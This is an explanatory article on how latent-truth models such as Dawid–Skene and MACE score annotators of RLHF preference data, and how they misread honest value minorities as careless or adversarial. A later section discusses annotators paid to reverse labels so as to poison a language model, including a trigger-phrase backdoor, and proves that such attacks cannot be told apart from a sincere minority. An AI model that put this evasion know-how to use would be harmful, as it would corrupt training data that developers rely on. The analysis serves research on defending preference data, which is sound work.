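# Honest minority preferences misread as unreliability by latent-truth annotator models

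## How annotators are scored without an answer key

Latent-truth models are statistical models that infer the right answer from labels on which people disagree. They assume that each item has one correct label, which nobody has observed. Using only the labels, they estimate the correct one for each item and a reliability score for each annotator (the person doing the labelling). The score is the estimated probability that the annotator gives the inferred label. Statisticians built an early model of this kind for medical records in the 1970s. Researchers now also fit such models to the human judgements that shape the behaviour of AI language models, where the "correct" label can depend on a person's values. Annotators in an honest minority read carefully and answer sincerely, but hold values that most of the others do not share. A latent-truth model can give them the same score as someone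 who clicks at random or lies on purpose.

The judgements are preference data, records of which of two or more AI responses a person judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They fit it so that preferred responses score higher. In the usual (Bradley–Terry) version, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses in the same data.

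In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) name tiredness and lack of expertise as reasons a single label may be unreliable, and add that unmonitored annotators will save effort by answering at random. They cite earlier work reporting more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, though that figure does not separate error from disagreement. Collectors therefore often have several people label the same comparison. They also want to identify bad annotators, since someone who clicks without reading is paid like everyone else and their labels end up in the training data.

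One way to check annotators is to mix in items with known answers. This works better for labeling pictures of birds than for judging preferences, because two careful people may want different things from a response. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, point out that this variety makes it hard to tell whether an annotator is making an effort. They propose check items that look like the ordinary ones but have highly certain answers. An attentive annotator with unusual values should pass, because the answers to these items depend little on values. The collector still has no answer key for all the other comparisons.

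Majority voting is a crude substitute for an answer key because it counts everyone equally. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) observe in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that several people who always pick the first option can together decide a vote. Giving trustworthy people more weight would help, but identifying them requires the correct labels, and working those out requires knowing whom to trust. Latent-truth models estimate both, repeatedly updating each from the other until the two sets of estimates are consistent.

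### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for patient records. When several doctors take a history from the same patient and their notes differ, the model estimates each doctor's error rate without the true answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces a large family of later models back to this one. These models all assume that each item has a single hidden label and treat disagreement as noise around it.

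Write $T_i$ for the hidden true label of item $i$, and $y_{ij}$ for the label that annotator $j$ gave it. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true label:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=P(y_{ij}=k\mid T_i=t).$$

A perfect annotator has ones on the diagonal of this table and zeros elsewhere. The model also uses $\pi_t$, the share of items whose true label is $t$. These quantities are all unknown at the start, so the procedure first guesses the true labels, normally from the votes, and then alternates between two updates.

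One update takes the guessed labels as given and fills in the tables. If $\gamma_{it}$ is the current probability that item $i$ has true label $t$, then

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}},\qquad \pi_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_{it}.$$

The sums for $C^{(j)}$ run over the items that annotator $j$ labelled, and $\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]$ is 1 when the annotator chose $k$ and 0 otherwise. In words: of the items that probably have true label $t$, what fraction did this person label $k$? The other update takes the tables as given and revises the labels by Bayes' theorem:

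$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s}\pi_s\prod_j C^{(j)}_{s\,y_{ij}}}.$$

Each round raises the likelihood of the observed votes or leaves it unchanged. The procedure stops when the estimates converge, possibly at a local optimum rather than the global one.

The product in the last formula assumes that annotators err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) justify this assumption in *Fast Dawid-Skene* by arguing that crowd workers generally do not know each other and cannot see each other's answers. That argument rules out copying, but strangers who share values can still give the same dissenting answer on the same items.

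In this worked example of one round, Ana, Ben and Cara each compare response A with response B on four prompts. The starting guess for each prompt is the share of votes for A.

| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cara | Probability of A at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.07 |

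The starting probabilities add up to 2 over four comparisons, so the share $\pi_A$ is one half. Ana chose A on comparisons 1 and 2, so her table entry for "gives A when A is correct" is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. Ben's is the same. Cara chose A on comparisons 1 and 4, so hers is (1 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67. Each annotator's entry for "gives B when B is correct" has the same value as their entry for A. On comparison 2, the votes A, A, B have probability 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.23 if A is correct and 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.02 if B is correct. The two shares are equal and cancel, so the probability that A is correct rises from 0.67 to 0.93.

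Using these new probabilities, the next round puts the diagonal entries at 0.95 for Ana and Ben and 0.53 for Cara. Further rounds take them to 1 and 0.5. At 0.5, Cara's votes multiply the odds by one, so they no longer affect any comparison, including the two where all three people agreed. The calculation does not take into account why Cara disagreed on the others.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same updates to preference votes, with a third label for ties, and averages the diagonal of each table to get one reliability score. Several recent schemes, including this one and *RE-PO* (2025), use such estimates in language-model training.

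This method can produce a different answer from majority voting. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, yet the estimated probability of category 1 is only 0.11. The third annotator has the best record of the three, and category 2 is four times as common. If the categories were equally common, the probability would be about 0.34, so the annotator's record is enough to overturn the vote. A lone annotator can therefore outweigh the majority, provided they have agreed with the consensus on other items.

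The consensus also determines whether the model treats Ana and Ben as always right or always wrong. Swapping all the hidden labels, so that every correct A becomes a correct B and vice versa, would make them always wrong but leave the votes in the table exactly as probable. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) uses a few items with known answers to choose between these two solutions. Without such items, the choice depends on the model's starting guess, which is the majority vote.

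### MACE and the spammer score

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, replaces the confusion matrix with a simpler model in which an annotator either tries or spams. For each label, annotator $j$ tries with probability $\theta_j$, and anyone who tries gives the true label. A spamming annotator follows a personal habit $\xi_j$ that is the same for every item, such as always choosing the first option. The probability of a correct label when the truth is $t$ is therefore $\theta_j+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(t)$, and $\theta_j$ serves as the measure of competence. Hovy and colleagues concede that annotators who try do not always succeed, but they wanted a model with few parameters. On three datasets with expert answers, the better of their two fitting methods gave values of $\theta_j$ that correlated at about 0.9 with how often each annotator was right, against 0.73 to 0.81 for plain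 agreement with the other annotators. But MACE attributes every label to either the truth or spam, so it cannot represent a careful annotator who sees the matter differently, and each dissent lowers that annotator's $\theta_j$.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, set out to measure whether an annotator's labels carry any information about the truth at all. With two labels, 1 and 0, an annotator's sensitivity $\alpha$ is the probability of answering 1 when the truth is 1, and the specificity $\beta$ is the probability of answering 0 when the truth is 0. A spammer in their sense is someone whose answer does not depend on the truth. Such a person says 1 equally often in both cases, so $\alpha=1-\beta$. Hence the spammer score:

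$$S=(\alpha+\beta-1)^2.$$

The name is a little misleading, since spammers are the people with a score near 0 and perfect annotators have a score of 1.

| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share correct, if both labels are equally common | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and conventional | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
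| Consistent contrarian | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Cara, once the estimates settle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Squaring removes the sign, so the contrarian scores as well as the careful conventional annotator. This makes sense if the aim is to recover a hidden truth. A vote of 1 from the contrarian multiplies the odds that the truth is 1 by $\alpha/(1-\beta)=0.1/0.9$, or one ninth, so the Dawid–Skene updates count each such vote as evidence for 0. In an earlier version of the work, *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (2011), Raykar and Yu simulated ten good annotators, ten spammers and ten malicious annotators who flipped their labels. The score ranked all ten spammers last and mixed the malicious annotators in with the good ones.

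A high spammer score does little to help someone who sincerely prefers the responses that others reject, because the model counts each of that person's votes for the other side. The same person gets only 0.1 on Huang and colleagues' averaged diagonal, and MACE, which has no setting for systematic inversion, would put $\theta_j$ near zero. Few people disagree with everyone about everything. Someone who shares the common view of factual blunders but departs from it on many questions of value falls, like Cara, between consistent agreement and consistent disagreement, where spammers also fall.

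### Four people behind one score

Cara's score of one half has several possible explanations. Cara may be careless, reading the responses but getting some comparisons wrong through haste, fatigue or a poor grasp of the guidelines. Cara may be a spammer, whose labels do not depend on the content of the item. If Cara chose each answer by tossing a coin, two matches with Ana in four comparisons would be the most likely result. Cara may be an attacker who knows which response is better but gives false labels on chosen items to change what the trained model does, which is called poisoning. A patient attacker would answer comparisons 1 and 3 correctly. Or Cara may belong to an honest minority, and comparisons 2 and 4 may be divisive items, on which the majority and the minority sincerely prefer different answers. The score cannot distinguish these explanations, because Cara's four votes are the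 same in each.

Separating these people takes evidence from outside the vote table. The rows below are what one would expect from the definitions.

| Annotator | Do the labels depend on the content? | Check items with an obvious answer | The same comparison a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Mostly | Passes many of them | Sometimes answers differently |
| Spammer | No | Passes only by luck | Answers at random, or with the same habit |
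| Attacker | Yes | Passes | Repeats the answer |
| Honest minority | Yes | Passes | Mostly repeats the answer |

The last two rows are the hard case because they hardly differ. The other rows are less distinct in practice than in the table. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so a changed answer does not prove carelessness. They also report that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background does, so a collector cannot expect to identify a minority by asking annotators for their country and culture.

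Low accuracy also doesn't prove spamming. Paun and colleagues had data from an online language game where seven players had confessed to spamming. The spammers' median accuracy was 55%, because always choosing the most common answer is often right. The best of them reached about 74%, while the weakest of nineteen established good players scored about 59%.

A collector can use these scores for reliability weighting, which counts an annotator's labels for more or less, or for reliability filtering, which removes annotators whose score falls below a threshold. Hovy and colleagues warn that when filtering is based on plain agreement, dropping the person who agrees least always improves overall agreement, whatever the quality of that person's work. The process therefore has no natural stopping point until only one annotator remains.

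### When a dissenting label is an error

Even if the collector knew that Cara was careful and sincere, whether Cara's two dissents were mistakes would depend on what the collector wanted from the annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of the practice, Coyne (2026) finds three different answers to what collectors want, mostly unstated, in the technical literature.

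On the extension account, annotators judge cases on behalf of the system's designers, who don't have time to judge them all. A label is wrong if the designers would have chosen otherwise, and they may legitimately remove annotators who diverge too far from them. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained model from 2022. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they set a soft cutoff for annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A latent-truth model, however, measures disagreement with the other annotators, which is only a proxy for disagreement with the designers. If most annotators misunderstood the instructions, someone who followed them correctly would get a low score.

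The evidence account treats annotators as witnesses, but what a dissenting label means depends on the question. If they are asked whether a stated drug dosage is correct, a dissenting label can be an error, and it makes sense to prefer annotators with expertise and check how well they agree. When the question is what a community finds offensive, the collector wants to estimate the spread of opinion, so removing dissenters falsifies the estimate. Coyne advises against agreement checks in this case and recommends recording the share of votes instead of the winner. In the annotator model in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a fully committed annotator prefers a response with probability equal to the share of the population that prefers it. On a question that splits people 70 to 30, careful annotators will therefore dissent 30% of the time without making a mistake.

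On the authority account, annotators give developers a reason to act because they are a representative sample of the public, a "mini-legislature" in Coyne's phrase. Within reasonable limits, their labels settle the matter and don't have to be accurate about anything. Removing dissenters takes away their vote, which outvoting them does not do. Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way of settling disagreements and is often thought to bind the losers too, particularly when they vote on many issues and may win on others. Reliability weighting undermines that condition because a person who dissents on some comparisons loses weight on all of them, which makes it harder for them to win on others.

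Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for failing to consider minority preferences where ethics requires it, and attributes it partly to developers who remove outliers, a practice from the extension account, on questions that call for one of the other accounts. Coyne proposes splitting annotation by subject. Designers could decide matters of tone, annotators could give evidence about facts and community standards, and a representative group could settle how a model handles political controversy. The Dawid–Skene model, as usually applied, instead has one table per annotator for all subjects, so a person's dissents on political questions reduce the weight of their judgement about dosages.

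There is still a good case for assuming a single truth. Paun and colleagues compared models of annotation with majority voting on four datasets with expert answers. The best models raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 88% to 94% on the data from the language game. On two easier datasets they made almost no difference. Many preference comparisons resemble these tasks, because one response gets the arithmetic wrong or ignores the question and people of all views choose the other. Detecting spam also requires some common reference point, since without one, an annotator who answers at random can't be distinguished from one with unpredictable taste. And DPO requires the developer to label one response in each pair as better. But none of the four datasets contained preferences, so the accuracy gains are evidence only for tasks with a single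 right answer and do not carry over to divisive items.

Huang and colleagues defend assuming a hidden label for preferences as well. They say the latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and serves as a statistical summary of conflicting votes. That is a reasonable view of the label, but it is harder to reconcile with their reliability score. They define the diagonal of an annotator's table as the probability of correctly identifying the true preference, yet one person's opinion is not incorrect just because it differs from a summary of many people's opinions.

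## Why an honest minority receives a low score

Cara's score rested on only four comparisons. A larger invented example shows how far values alone can lower a score. Suppose that 80% of annotators belong to a majority and 20% to an honest minority. Each group has a group truth for every comparison, which is the label its members would give when labelling carefully. Each annotator gives their group's truth with probability 0.95 and otherwise slips. The two group truths differ on a share $d$ of the comparisons, the divisive items, and match on the rest. The model infers the majority's group truth on every comparison.

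In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated annotators with the same 80/20 split and found that standard latent-truth models recovered the minority's opinions less accurately as the share of divisive items grew. The calculations here are illustrations that follow from the assumptions and do not describe any real group of annotators.

### The score

A majority member agrees with the inferred label 95% of the time. A minority member does so on 95% of the shared items but on only 5% of the divisive ones, where agreeing with the majority takes a slip. The minority member's reliability score is therefore

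$$p=0.95(1-d)+0.05d=0.95-0.9d.$$

| Share of divisive items | Minority member's score | Weight of each vote | What the score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 2.94 | As reliable as the majority |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.21 | Somewhat careless |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Clicking at random |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | −1.21 | Adversarial |

The annotators are equally careful in all four rows. The last two readings are standard. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) uses a version of the Dawid–Skene model with a single accuracy per annotator. It calls annotators spammers if their accuracy is one half and adversarial if it is lower.

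Being more careful does not always raise a minority member's score. If they give their group's answer with probability $c$, and a share $d$ of the items are divisive, their score is $c(1-d)+(1-c)d$. At $d=0.5$ the score is 0.5 for any $c$. When more than half the items are divisive, carelessness raises the score. At $d=0.8$, a minority member who makes mistakes 15% of the time scores 0.29, while one who makes mistakes 5% of the time scores 0.23.

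### From score to vote weight

If an annotator with score $p$ votes for response A, that vote has probability $p$ if A is correct and $1-p$ if B is correct. It therefore multiplies the odds on A by $p/(1-p)$. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors in the Dawid–Skene updates into a sum, to which each vote contributes

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

for the side it supports. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the side with the larger total wins. A majority member's vote has weight $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$.

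This is a good rule when its assumptions hold. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) proves that the rule is optimal when every annotator's error rate is known, each item has one true label, and errors are independent. In the example, though, the minority's "error rate" consists mostly of differences in values.

At $d=0.8$ the minority's negative weight can make the model infer an answer that nobody chose, even when both groups agree. Suppose four minority members and one majority member all choose A. The total for A is 2.94 − 4 × 1.21 ≈ −1.89, so the model infers B.

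### How the inferred truth and the scores reinforce each other

Suppose each comparison goes to a random panel of five people and a fifth of the items are divisive. Some panels will contain three minority members and two majority members. In a plain vote on a divisive item, the minority's label wins three to two. With weights, the three minority votes add up to 3.62 and the two majority votes to 5.89, so the model gives the majority's label a probability of 0.91.

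After weighting, the minority's label can win only if at least four of the five panel members belong to the minority. Ignoring slips, this reduces the share of divisive items it wins from about 5.8% under a plain vote to about 0.7%.

The lost votes then lower the scores further. When the model next updates its tables, it counts 0.91 of an error against each of the three minority members, even though their side had more votes on that item. Suppose we start from unweighted votes, allow for slips, and take the likelier label as correct in each round. A minority member's score starts at 0.81, because the minority's label still wins some panels. The resulting weights remove most of those wins, so the score drops to 0.79 and then settles at 0.78. It stays slightly above 0.77 because the minority's label still wins a few panels.

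The loop depends on how steeply the weights rise with the score. The log-odds weight goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, as it did for Ana and Ben in the four-comparison example. *Cheaper and Better* (2015), a paper on selecting workers, warns that this makes the weights overconfident and uses a linear weight for stability. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, derive a bound on the error of a weighted vote. For two labels, the weights that make this bound tightest are proportional to $2p-1$.

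With linear weights and the opening scores, a minority vote counts 0.63 and a majority vote 0.89, so three minority votes (1.88) beat two majority votes (1.78). Every panel gives the same result as a plain vote, and the minority's score stays at 0.81. This gentler formula prevents the feedback in this case but would not reverse it. If the minority's score had already fallen to 0.77 and the majority's had risen to 0.95, the three minority votes would lose by 1.62 to 1.80.

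*RE-PO* trains a language model on preferences weighted by annotator reliability, and it estimates that reliability by comparing annotators' labels with the preferences the model has learned so far. This creates a feedback loop, because the reliability scores also affect what the model learns. On MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 annotators, the method lowered the scores of people who consistently disagreed with the model, even when it began by assuming that annotators were 95% or 99% reliable. The paper describes these annotators as noisy, but a group with unusual values would also disagree consistently with a model trained mostly on other people's labels.

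Huang and colleagues state that their reliability scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, so that someone who labels many ambiguous ones "will not be unfairly penalized". This is partly true, because the Dawid–Skene updates count a dissent against an annotator in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the other answer. But the model can assign a high probability to one answer even when annotators are divided. In the example, three majority votes against two minority votes give the majority's label a probability of 0.998, so each dissent counts almost as a full error. The score also doesn't adjust for the share of divisive comparisons each annotator labels. If a fifth of one minority member's comparisons are divisive and half of another's are, they score 0.77 and 0.50 for the same quality of work.

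### Why a confusion matrix does not solve this

The full Dawid–Skene model has a table for each annotator instead of a single score, which might seem to leave room for a minority's pattern of dissent. In preference data, however, the labels are usually "first response" and "second response", and collectors often randomise the order. The majority's choice on a divisive item is then equally likely to come first or second. At $d=0.2$, a minority member's table is

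| | Says "first" | Says "second" |
|---|---|---|
| First is correct | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Second is correct | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The table's rows record which position held the correct response, so it can capture a habit such as favouring whichever response comes first. It has no row for religion, politics or any other topic on which the annotator disagrees with the majority. Both diagonal entries equal the score, so the table adds no information to it. Huang and colleagues' third label, for ties, does not distinguish topics either.

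The table can capture more about an annotator when labels have fixed meanings. Suppose annotators judge whether responses are safe, and the minority is stricter. The majority considers half of the items safe, including all the divisive ones. At $d=0.2$, a minority member says "safe" on 59% of the items that the majority considers safe, and "unsafe" on 95% of the others. The model can then give this person's "safe" votes more weight (2.47) than their "unsafe" votes (0.84). This accounts for the strictness, but still treats it as an error to correct for.

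Real safety ratings produce a similar table. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) fitted the Dawid–Skene model to DICES, two sets of chatbot safety ratings with 172 and 123 raters. The estimated probability that a rater would say "safe" when the inferred truth was "safe" was 0.50 to 0.61, close to chance. For "unsafe" it was 0.78 to 0.83. The model assigned more than 99% probability to its inferred label on 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other.

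Kohli concludes that the model mistakes legitimate disagreement for incompetence. That explanation fits the estimates, but the test did not independently check which dissenting raters were careful. Kohli also points out that the comparison uses raw vote shares as its standard, which puts a model designed to find a single truth at a disadvantage. The result is good evidence that the model discards the spread of opinion, but weaker evidence about why raters dissented.

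Splitting the items by topic would only partly help. If a collector knew which comparisons were divisive and fitted a separate table for them, minority members would score 0.95 on the shared items and regain their full weight there. On the divisive items they would score 0.05, which gives their votes a weight of −2.94, so the model would treat each vote as strong evidence for the opposite answer. As long as the model assumes that each item has one true answer, more detailed scoring cannot make minority votes on divisive items count towards the answers they were cast for.

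Usually the collector does not know who belongs to which group either. Gao and Zhou analyse a case with two equal groups of annotators and two types of item. Each group is right 80% of the time on one type and guesses on the other. One type is rare, making up about $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ items. The Dawid–Skene method gives most of the weight to the group that is good at the common type. Under the conditions of their theorem, with probability at least 0.3, the method makes at least one error for every eight rare items. The error of plain majority voting, by contrast, shrinks exponentially as annotators are added. Every item here has a correct answer, because the groups differ in knowledge and not in values, but giving each annotator one score across both types still causes errors. Gao and Zhou comment that a more general confusion matrix helps with several types of item, but that the main difficulty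 is not knowing the annotators' types.

### A careless annotator with the same score

A minority member at $d=0.2$ receives the same score, 0.77, and the same vote weight, 1.21, as a careless majority member who gives the wrong answer on 23% of items of every kind.

| | Minority members | Careless annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability score | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Depart from the inferred truth on shared items | 5% | 23% |
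| Depart from it on divisive items | 95% | 23% |
| Two of them depart on the same item | 18% of items | 5% of items |
| Correlation between their departures | 0.73 | 0 |

The correlation shows the difference most clearly. Two minority members both depart from the inferred truth with probability 0.95² on divisive items and 0.05² on shared ones, which averages 0.1825 over all items. If their departures were independent, the figure would be 0.23² = 0.0529. Dividing the excess by the variance of one person's departures gives

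$$\rho=\frac{0.1825-0.0529}{0.77\times0.23}\approx0.73.$$

Two careless annotators whose mistakes are independent have a correlation of zero. Over 500 comparisons that both people label, the two minority members would dissent together about 91 times and the two careless annotators about 26 times. The vote table contains this difference, but the reliability score averages over one person's items, so it cannot show where the dissents fall or who else made them. Only the minority pair violates the model's independence assumption, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption.

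Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, used the covariances between users' answers to find a minority. They simulated 150 users who compared clips of a hopping robot. Of these, 110 preferred fast forward movement and 40 preferred height. They calculated a weight for each user from the covariances. The majority's weights were mostly above zero, and the minority's were around or below it. A clustering method found the two groups without being given the number of groups. When the researchers then inferred labels separately for each group, about 1% of the minority's labels were wrong and none of the majority's were.

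The method could no longer tell the groups apart later in training, when the robot had learned to do both things and the users agreed about the clips. A minority is visible in the votes only if it disagrees with the majority on some comparisons. The method also needs every user to label every comparison, whereas preference datasets often have only a few labels per comparison. Correlated dissent does not prove sincerity either, since attackers who coordinate their labels also dissent together.

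Real reliability scores can be ambiguous in the same way. Huang and colleagues' scores for MultiPref annotators average 0.646, and most lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Their model has three labels, so random clicking would score about a third, and the numbers are not directly comparable with 0.77. They attribute scores below 0.4 mainly to people who labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. For everyone else, we can't tell from the score how much of the shortfall comes from carelessness and how much from taste.

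### When the harm is small

The low score matters little when few items are divisive. In the example, three minority votes still outweigh two majority votes as long as $d$ is below about 8%, so, ignoring slips, weighting doesn't change any panel's result on a divisive item. On shared items, a lower weight rarely affects the result because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

Even at $d=0.2$, most of the minority's loss comes from choosing a single winner. The majority's label already wins on about 94% of divisive items under plain voting. Weighting raises this to more than 99%, which changes the winning label on only about 1% of all comparisons. Weighting has a larger effect if a developer trains on the individual votes. The minority's share of the training signal on divisive items is 20% with equal weights, but log-odds weights reduce it to about 9% at $d=0.2$ and to zero at $d=0.5$.

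Reliability filtering does more damage than weighting because a small rise in the share of divisive items can remove the whole minority. With a threshold of 0.8, the whole minority stays in the data while fewer than about 17% of items are divisive. Above that share, the filter removes all its members except those who score above the threshold by chance. The collector then also loses their votes on the shared items, where they are as accurate as anyone else. Weighting alone keeps the original votes, so someone can later reanalyse them with a different model.

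### When the groups are equal in size

If each group contains half of the annotators, the votes support a solution that takes one group as the standard just as well as a solution that takes the other, so chance can decide between them. Suppose 100 annotators, 50 from each group, label every item, and a fifth of the items are divisive. The initial votes on those items are nearly tied, so slips determine which label wins. If one group's label wins 51% of them, that group's members get slightly higher scores, and their extra weight tips more of the close votes in their favour. If the model takes the likelier label as correct in each round, the group's share of wins rises from 51% to 59%, then to about 95%, and then to practically all of them. The other half of the annotators end up with a score of 0.77.

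With random panels of five, the same small advantage has no effect, because three votes still outweigh two. The inferred label on a divisive item depends on which group has more members on that panel, so similar comparisons can receive opposite labels.

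## Limits on telling a minority from a coordinated attack

Correlated dissent can distinguish an honest minority from careless annotators, but not from attackers who have agreed on their answers. If the attackers give the same labels an honest minority would give, no statistic computed from the labels can distinguish the two groups.

### The argument as a proof

Two hypothetical annotation projects have the same comparisons, number of annotators and way of assigning work. In both, four fifths of the annotators share the common values and give the common answer 95% of the time. In project S, the remaining fifth sincerely prefer the opposite response on one topic, such as how a model should discuss religion. In project P, the remaining fifth hold the common values, but somebody pays them to reverse their choices on that topic.

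Either way, a member of this fifth gives the common answer with probability 0.05 on the topic and 0.95 elsewhere. Every possible table of labels $L$ is therefore equally probable in the two projects: $P_S(L)=P_P(L)$. Take any rule that uses the table to keep or discard the fifth's labels, and let $g(L)$ be the probability that it discards them when the table is $L$. Then

$$P_S(\text{discard})=\sum_L P_S(L)\,g(L)=\sum_L P_P(L)\,g(L)=P_P(\text{discard}).$$

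If this probability is $q$, the rule removes the honest minority with probability $q$ and accepts the attack with probability $1-q$. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. A filter that stops 95% of such attacks also removes 95% of such minorities. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the same bound of one half in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for any two situations that produce the same distribution of preference labels.

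The rule can be a Dawid–Skene model, a clustering method or a neural network. Giving it the text of the prompts and responses doesn't help, because the text is the same in both projects.

More data don't help either. If a collector starts out believing that one in ten such groups is paid, the probability is still one in ten after a million labels. The decision then depends on how bad each mistake would be. At that probability, discarding the labels makes sense only if accepting an attack is more than nine times as bad as silencing a minority.

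### Where real attackers would differ

The proof assumes that the attackers copy the minority perfectly, which is hard to do. They would have to know which comparisons a sincere minority would reverse, how often its members make mistakes and how much they disagree among themselves. Attackers who follow written instructions may be too uniform, for instance by reversing close calls as consistently as clear ones. They may also rush through the comparisons they weren't paid to distort and make more mistakes on them. But to recognise excessive uniformity, the collector has to know how varied a sincere minority's labels would be.

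The proof also assumes that both groups want the same thing. An attacker may want something no sincere group wants, such as making the model misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt. If the phrase is meaningless, a difference in values would poorly explain why annotators dissent when it appears. But an attacker who wants the model to favour a political party needs much the same labels as that party's sincere supporters would give.

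The argument works for any share that is the same in both projects, not only one fifth. But controlling many accounts costs money, so an attacker may prefer a few accounts that label a lot. That pattern would look different from a minority spread evenly among the annotators.

An attacker who knows what the collector looks for can remove most of these signs by working more carefully. Checking for them still makes attacks take more effort, but it can't stop the patient attacker described in the proof.

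### What repeated answers reveal

Saravanan and colleagues study the related question of how much one can learn from a set of preference labels about why people disagree. They code a choice of response A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. They measure lasting disagreement by $\tau$, the variance between people's average answers to the same comparison. It is zero if everyone is equally undecided and large if people hold fixed, opposing views.

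Suppose that 80% of labels on a comparison favour A, that each person labels it once, and that nobody may abstain. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these labels are compatible with any $\tau$ from 0 to 0.64. Up to 40% of people might have no preference at all and be choosing only because the form requires it. Asking the same people again narrows this down:

| What lies behind the 80/20 split | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | $\tau$ |
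|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.8 | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| 60% always choose A, 40% have no preference and toss a coin | 32% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 80% always choose A, 20% sincerely always choose B | 32% | 0% | 0.64 |
| 80% always choose A, 20% always choose B for pay | 32% | 0% | 0.64 |

The gap between the two percentages is always $\tau/2$, so repeated questions identify $\tau$. They cannot distinguish the last two rows, because someone paid to choose B will choose it again.

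*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that, without information about who gave which label, no estimator that minimises an average loss can consistently recover how much people differ in the strength of their preferences. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough to recover it.

The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires a lot of data. Suppose a collector wants to know with 95% confidence whether $\tau$ for one comparison lies above a threshold, and the true value is 0.1 away from it. Under their formula, about 15,000 people would have to answer that comparison twice. The formula is conservative, and their simulations used at most 64 such pairs of answers per comparison. All their data were synthetic, so the number needed with real annotators is unknown.

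### Two options or three

A collector might also try to infer hidden annotator types from their choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, state that pairwise preferences cannot identify the hidden distribution of annotators' preferences and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. They credit this to Qin and colleagues, but the paper they cite, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), and its result is narrower than the survey's version.

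Its negative result concerns people who each make a single two-way comparison. Suppose half prefer long responses and the other half prefer short ones equally strongly. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the first half choose the longer response with probability $p$, the second half choose it with probability $1-p$, so the average is always one half. A population that doesn't care about length would produce the same data, however many people took part.

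With three options, people's choices can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of the people give a long, a medium and a short response scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Only about 12% would choose the medium response as their favourite, and 44% would choose each of the others. Indifferent people would choose each option a third of the time.

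Chidambaram and colleagues take the positive half of the result from a 2012 paper in econometrics. One choice per person among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of preferences, given infinitely many people and the following conditions:

- Each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry model.
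- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.
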